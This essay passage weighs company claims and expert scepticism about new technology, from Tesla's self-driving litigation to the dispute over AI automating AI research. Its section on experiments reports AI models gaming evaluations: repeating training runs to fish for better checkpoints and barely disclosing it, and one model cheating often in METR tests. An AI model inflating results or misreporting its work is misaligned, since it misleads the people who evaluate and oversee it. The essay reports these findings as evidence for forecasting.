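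Buyers have had more success in court with the claim about hardware because it describes the car they were buying. One of them, Thomas LoSavio, paid $8,000 for two software packages in early 2017. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin wrote that if Tesla meant its hardware was sufficient for high or full automation, the complaint "plainly alleges sufficient falsity" (quoted in Transport Topics' *Judge*). Her order, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), let buyers sue as a group over the hardware claim, which had been on Tesla's website for almost eight years. She did not allow a group suit over the cross-country claim because too few buyers were likely to have seen it.

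On 16 October 2026 the appeal court overturned that order, finding that buyers had not all seen the same statement. It did not decide whether the statement was true (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). Another owner had already filed a proposed nationwide class action, *Waller vs. Tesla Inc* (2026), over older hardware. Most complaints never reach a judge. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* describes contracts that send disputes to private arbitration, and reports a newspaper's count of 920 consumer cases that Tesla settled in ten years.

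In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were misleading, because cars with those features could not operate as autonomous vehicles (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). The DMV did not have to prove what Musk believed or what each buyer had read. The judge wrote that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla changed its wording, and in February 2026 the DMV decided not to suspend the company's sales. Tesla also sued that month to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV never proved anyone was confused and that no one could buy or use the features without seeing clear warnings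 (Teslarati's *Tesla sues California DMV over Autopilot and FSD advertising ruling*).

A Seoul court ruled on 29 October 2026 that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" option did not promise driving without human intervention, and that later features depended on technical progress and regulatory approval (The Straits Times' *Seoul court dismisses lawsuit by Tesla owners seeking refunds for ‘Full Self-Driving’*). A consumer group has since complained to South Korea's Fair Trade Commission that Tesla sold the option for cars that cannot activate it (InsideEVs' *Tesla Sold FSD To Koreans Who Still Can't Use It*). An owner in Texas did get his money back in 2026, but only because Tesla failed to respond in small-claims court (Playtech.ro's *Proprietar de Tesla câștigă în instanță 9.300 de euro pentru promisiunile FSD*).

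These cases show that a company's more careful forecasts can be found in its warnings to investors and letters to regulators. Tesla's were closer to what happened than Musk's public dates. None of the cases required anyone to decide how likely full autonomy had been by a given date.

### Weighing a company's claim

A company may know about unpublished results, so its announcements can be useful evidence. How much a claim should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the company is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose past trends give a product a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date. If companies announce such a date in 80% of cases where they will meet it and 40% of cases where they won't, the announcement doubles the odds and raises the chance to about 18%. If they would announce it in 80% of cases either way, the chance stays at 10%.

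Actions that would hurt the company if it is wrong deserve more weight. Suppose it accepts legal liability for crashes in 60% of cases where the product will be ready and only 5% where it won't. If it accepts liability, the estimated chance that the product will be ready rises from 10% to about 57%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning is useful for judging Tesla. LoSavio's lawyers presented evidence in 2025 that the company had never applied to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California. In South Korea, its Level 2 certification leaves the driver liable. Such signs can also mislead. An industry expert told Korea JoongAng Daily that some of the features might meet Level 3 and that Tesla may have chosen the lower level because of liability. Anyone who looked only at California's permits would also have missed Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin.

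A company's claims are probably most informative about what its own systems can already do and least informative about customers, regulators and competitors. Amodei's forecast for AI-written code was more accurate for Anthropic than for the rest of the industry. Hassabis was roughly right about when AI would solve a Millennium problem but wrong about who would do it. Mayland told Reynolds that weighing such claims made a forecaster "a bullshit filter". He had expected the other panelists to give Hassabis's statement more weight.

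Biased dates can still be useful. The students' predictions were three weeks too early on average, but their correlation with the actual finishing times was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Someone who knew the usual delay could have corrected the dates and predicted the finishing times quite well. For AI, Todd's comparison of company leaders' promises with results suggests multiplying a promised six months by between one and three.

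No multiplier can correct for projects that never finish. Four of the 37 students had not handed in a thesis when the records ended two semesters later, and the average delay excludes them. About 40% of the curriculum teams gave up, and so did Ford. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of how likely a company is to abandon its project and how late the project will be if it is finished.

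## When specialist scepticism has been well calibrated

Anyone who discounts a company's announced date also has to decide how far to trust the specialists who dispute it. Psychologists have studied when professional judgement deserves trust, mostly in jobs where people make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Forecasting a new technology does not involve such repeated decisions, so their research only partly applies.

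### What research on judgement predicts

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and admired how quickly they made good decisions. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only if the situations they face are regular enough to contain clues to what will happen and they have enough practice to learn those clues.

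An experienced fire commander can often sense that a building is about to collapse, and neonatal nurses have spotted dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. Skilled intuition is also possible in poker, where good players learn which bets are favourable even though they lose many of them. A trader's hunch about a share deserves less trust, since any public information that predicted the price would already have changed it. People's confidence in a hunch is a poor guide to its accuracy, because they cannot tell whether the hunch comes from skill.

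Kahneman and Klein also summarise a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions. He found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers, physicists and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The first group had more predictable outcomes and better feedback, and often worked with things that didn't change while being examined.

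Political forecasting lacks most of these advantages. In Philip Tetlock's long study, highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the difficulty of the task rather than to the specialists, because political events depend too much on chance. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise is real but develops only under conditions they can specify.

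A first-of-its-kind technology gives forecasters very little feedback. A fire commander soon learns whether a floor held, but the answer on Shladover's date of 2075 will come too late to be much use to anyone who was working in 2016. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for situations that teach the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, but who gave them the disease by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands to check. Vannevar Bush was in a slightly similar position when he doubted long-range missiles and also advised the government not to fund them, because his advice could help make his forecast come true.

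Newcomb was an astronomer, Rutherford a physicist and Bridson a mathematician, and Shanteau found real expertise in all three professions. Kahneman and Klein's explanation would be that expertise is "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks and not at others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Mathematicians get excellent feedback on whether a proof works, but almost none on how soon a machine will find one.

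One can reasonably object to applying this research to technology. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but some specialists calculate instead. Kalra and Paddock, for example, did not need years of feedback to work out how many miles a test fleet must drive. New machines also contain familiar parts, so an engineer may know a lot about the sensors in a car that nobody has built. Superforecasters have since predicted political events fairly well up to a year ahead, so Kahneman and Klein's claim that such forecasting is "simply impossible" can hold only for longer periods.

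Research comparing simple statistical formulas with human judges helps explain why trend extrapolation so often beats specialists. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, in which the judges were mostly clinical psychologists, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated 29 individual clinicians. Nearly all the formulas diagnosed new patients better than the clinicians they copied, because a formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts.

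This research provides no way to predict whether specialists without feedback will be too doubtful or too hopeful. McKinsey's executives and the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 erred in opposite directions. Readers need something more specific to decide which doubts to trust.

### Four rules and twelve cases

Four rules seem plausible in the light of the cases so far:

- Doubt is sounder about deployment than about capability.
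- It is sounder for physical or safety-critical work, where rare failures matter, than for digital work that people can check cheaply.
- It is sounder when the doubter names a measurable obstacle than when the doubter considers a kind of thinking beyond machines.
- It is sounder in the form "not by this date" than as "never" or "not for decades".

The table classifies twelve doubts, or forecasts of little change, by the features in these rules. "Open-ended" means the doubter gave no date.

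| Doubt | Result | Stage | Work | Grounds | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb on passenger aircraft | Wrong | Capability | Physical | Measurable obstacle | Open-ended |
| Rutherford on atomic power | Wrong | Capability | Physical | Measurable obstacle | Open-ended |
| Bush on intercontinental missiles | Wrong | Deployment | Physical | Measurable obstacle | Never |
| Radiologists on losing their jobs | Right so far | Deployment | Safety-critical | Measurable obstacle | Open-ended |
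| Specialists in 2015 on wind costs | Wrong so far | Deployment | Physical | Other | Dated |
| Brooks on driverless taxis in ten cities | Right | Deployment | Physical | Other | Dated |
| Brooks on taxis with free choice of stops in one city | Wrong | Deployment | Physical | Other | Dated |
| Superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture | Right | Deployment | Physical | Other | Dated |
| Superforecasters on Olympiad gold | Wrong | Capability | Digital | Other | Dated |
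| Mathematicians in 2025 on famous open problems | Wrong | Capability | Digital | Kind of thinking | Open-ended |
| Krishna on the share of code written by AI | Right for the industry | Deployment | Digital | Other | Dated |
| AI Digest entrants on AI revenue | Wrong | Deployment | Digital | Other | Dated |

Someone else might classify a few of these differently. The superforecasters count as right about hydrogen and carbon capture only because they were closer than the more hopeful specialists. Only four of the twelve doubts were right, but this is weak evidence about sceptics in general, since people remember the doubts that failed. Comparisons within the table are more useful, though the same bias may affect them.

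The deployment rule does best, because four of the eight doubts about deployment were right and none of the four about capability were. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has made a similar observation. He thinks AI models become more impressive at the pace enthusiasts predict, but more useful at the pace sceptics predict.

AI revenue is the strongest evidence against that rule. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest entrants were probably more optimistic about AI's near-term progress than almost anyone else, yet revenue came to nearly twice their median forecast. Scepticism about deployment was also too strong for driverless taxis, which reached their first large city about eight years before Brooks's date, and for wind power, whose costs fell much faster than specialists expected. Some doubts about capability, meanwhile, have been right. Anyone who doubted Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction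 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years was correct, as were the people who doubted that software would outperform radiologists within five.

Revenue may be different because a company can sell software to millions of people without building a plant or getting permission from each city. If so, doubts would be sounder when deployment needs new physical equipment. That rule would fit AI revenue and hydrogen, but not wind power or city taxis.

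Sceptics were right slightly more often about physical and safety-critical work (three of eight cases) than about digital work (one of four), but the difference is too small to mean much. They were right about laundry-folding robots, which are still slower than a shop employee, and wrong about mathematical proofs, which a computer can check line by line. But they were also wrong about aircraft, missiles, wind turbines, city taxis and the robot that ran a half-marathon, all of which are physical. Krishna's doubt about code proved right, even though code is digital and programmers can often test it easily.

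Part of the trouble is that physical work does not always require near-perfect safety. The Wright brothers could succeed without showing that the next million flights would be safe, whereas a driverless taxi company has to worry about accidents that happen once in millions of miles. A narrower rule about rare failures might therefore be better, but it would apply to only a few of these cases, including Brooks's failed forecast for one city.

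The rule of trusting specialists who cite a measurable obstacle does badly, although it sounds the most sensible. Of the four doubts based on such obstacles, only the radiologists' has held up, and it rested on the large share of their work that does not involve reading images. The three famous doubts that failed were Newcomb's, based on a scaling law, Rutherford's, based on an energy balance, and Bush's, based on figures for range and cost.

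The famous sceptical predictions failed because each relied on an obstacle that applied to only one method. By contrast, the two-year wait for a Millennium Prize applies to every proof, however it is found, so Mayland was right to build his forecast around it. A sceptic's figure therefore deserves more weight if it would apply to any design. Even then, people may reach the goal without removing the obstacle, as driverless taxi companies did when they opened without completing the test mileage RAND had calculated.

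Doubts that computers could do whole kinds of thinking also have a poor record, though the table has only one example. Dreyfus is another example. He was right to doubt Simon's deadlines, but his claims about what digital computers could not do were too sweeping.

Dreyfus's record is also the best illustration of the rule that doubts with dates are more reliable. In the table, three of the seven dated doubts were right, compared with one of the five undated ones. This is partly a matter of logic, because anyone who says that something will never happen also implies that it won't happen by 2030. For the same event, a dated doubt is therefore at least as likely to prove right as an undated one. But the superforecasters who doubted that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 were wrong despite giving a date, and some undated doubts have held up very well, such as Newcomb's view that airships would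 not compete with steamships for freight.

### How much twelve cases can show

Even the deployment rule has weak support. If the rule were useless and the twelve cases were independent, all four successes would still fall among the eight deployment cases by chance about one time in seven. The cases are not independent, because Brooks made two of the forecasts and five of the doubts concern recent AI. Counting each technology once leaves about seven separate cases, or fewer if hydrogen, carbon capture and wind power count as one.

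Rules chosen after the event are also likely to look better than they are. Suppose each of seven doubts was right or wrong by the toss of a coin. A useless rule would classify at least six correctly about 6% of the time, so someone who tried eleven unrelated useless rules would have roughly an even chance of finding one that did that well. The four rules here come from the same history that the table uses to test them, and the amendments about physical equipment, rare failures and alternative designs were added after it was known which cases failed. A fairer test would apply the rules to questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

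### The dispute over automated AI research

One such question is whether AI will soon do AI research without people. If it could, each system might design a better successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement and disagree about how soon it will start and how far it would go.

Patel recently moved towards the early dates. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. In a video essay of 13 November 2026, quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he said AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months". He also predicted that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

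Patel still considers current AI worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI does best where it can measure its own success, as in mathematics, and that much AI research is like this. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI that was good only at AI research could then produce models that were better at everything else. He imagines as much progress in one year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

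Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that defining the measurement is the hard part. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague idea such as "useful" into a score that a model cannot raise by cheating. Patel replies that good measures already exist and that improvements found with one tend to help with others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve machine translation.

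Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom he debated on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo's at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He accepts that AI will help with research, but sees too little evidence that better software alone could keep accelerating progress through many rounds of improvement if computing power and data stayed fixed.

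Both men acknowledge that their disagreement is smaller than it sounds. If the explosion has not happened by 2029, that will favour Erdil's forecast by only about 1.6 to 1, since he gave that outcome a probability of about 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. If it has happened, that will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1.

### Experiments and company reports

Experiments have mostly supported the doubters so far. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Their results were compared with those of a method that people had recently invented and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35%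 on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing useful.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Two newer models did not match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they describe progress as exceptionally fast. Their evidence comes from a single invention, which is a narrow basis for judging a whole field.

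Researchers at Princeton and several other institutions gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for each. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they were poor at choosing which idea to pursue and at abandoning dead ends. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that many encouraging earlier tests had covered only narrow tasks whose success was easy to verify.

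Evidence from inside AI companies weighs against scepticism. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People remained in charge of the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the investigation.

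In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual speed is not the same as the company's speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

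However, METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. So a company can understate its progress as well as exaggerate it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

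In six months, the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to AI coding tools grew 100-fold, but the company cautioned that such numbers "do not measure research progress on their own", as quoted in Zvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". That month, Google DeepMind reported that people still had to steer or contribute to most of its code changes.

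METR's findings surprised many specialists, including its own staff, who had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Zvi points out. Even Kokotajlo had given such a result only about a 4% chance. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The most recent errors have therefore come from too much scepticism, even among people known for predicting early dates.

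### What the rules imply

The deployment rule suggests trusting doubts about AI's effects on the economy more than doubts about its research ability. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan likewise takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides some support, reporting that Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

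An AI company can use a new research system on the day it works, without building a fleet or persuading customers. The gap between capability and deployment in AI research may be only weeks, so sceptics cannot assume the long delay that made Brooks right about ten cities.

The experiments show that AI research may be hard to check even though it is digital work, which weakens one argument against the doubters. When a model inflates its own results, a person has to examine every claim. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR's estimate of the longest task the model could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating (Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Patel and Wu disagree mainly about how much of AI research is easy to check, like a training method with a clear score, and how much is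 hard to check, like the choice of which question deserves a month of work.

The clearest measurable obstacle to an intelligence explosion is the weak feedback from AI to AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, progress never fades if each gain produces another at least as large. Naam's estimate implies that each gain produces one only a tenth to a fifth as large, so the gains fade and add up to between 1.11 and 1.25 times the first. Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

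Under the obstacle rule, Naam's estimate deserves more weight than the common claim that AI lacks "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, but it deserves little under the deployment rule because it is a doubt about capability. The table supports the deployment rule, and Naam's estimate has the same weakness as Newcomb's and Bush's figures. It measures the loop with today's methods, and a new method could make the loop stronger. Epoch AI has begun to make the "taste" objection easier to measure by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. If the ratings for choosing research questions stay low while the others rise, the doubters will have better evidence.

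The rule about dates supports doubt that full automation will arrive in 2027 more than doubt that it will arrive before 2040. The case against doubting digital capabilities applies to both dates, so the two conflict. Erdil's forecast deals with this conflict fairly well because it is a probability, whereas several of the failed doubts in the table were nearly certain. If the explosion comes before 2029, Erdil's 20% will receive a Brier penalty of 0.64, which is poor, but a 2% forecast would receive 0.96. If it does not come, the penalties will be 0.04 and almost zero, so the extra confidence would improve the score very little.

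Two of Erdil's other predictions can be checked much sooner. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought there was at least an even chance that robots would be able to fold laundry by 2026. Whether they can by then now depends on Erdil, one of the more cautious people in the debate, being right about robots.
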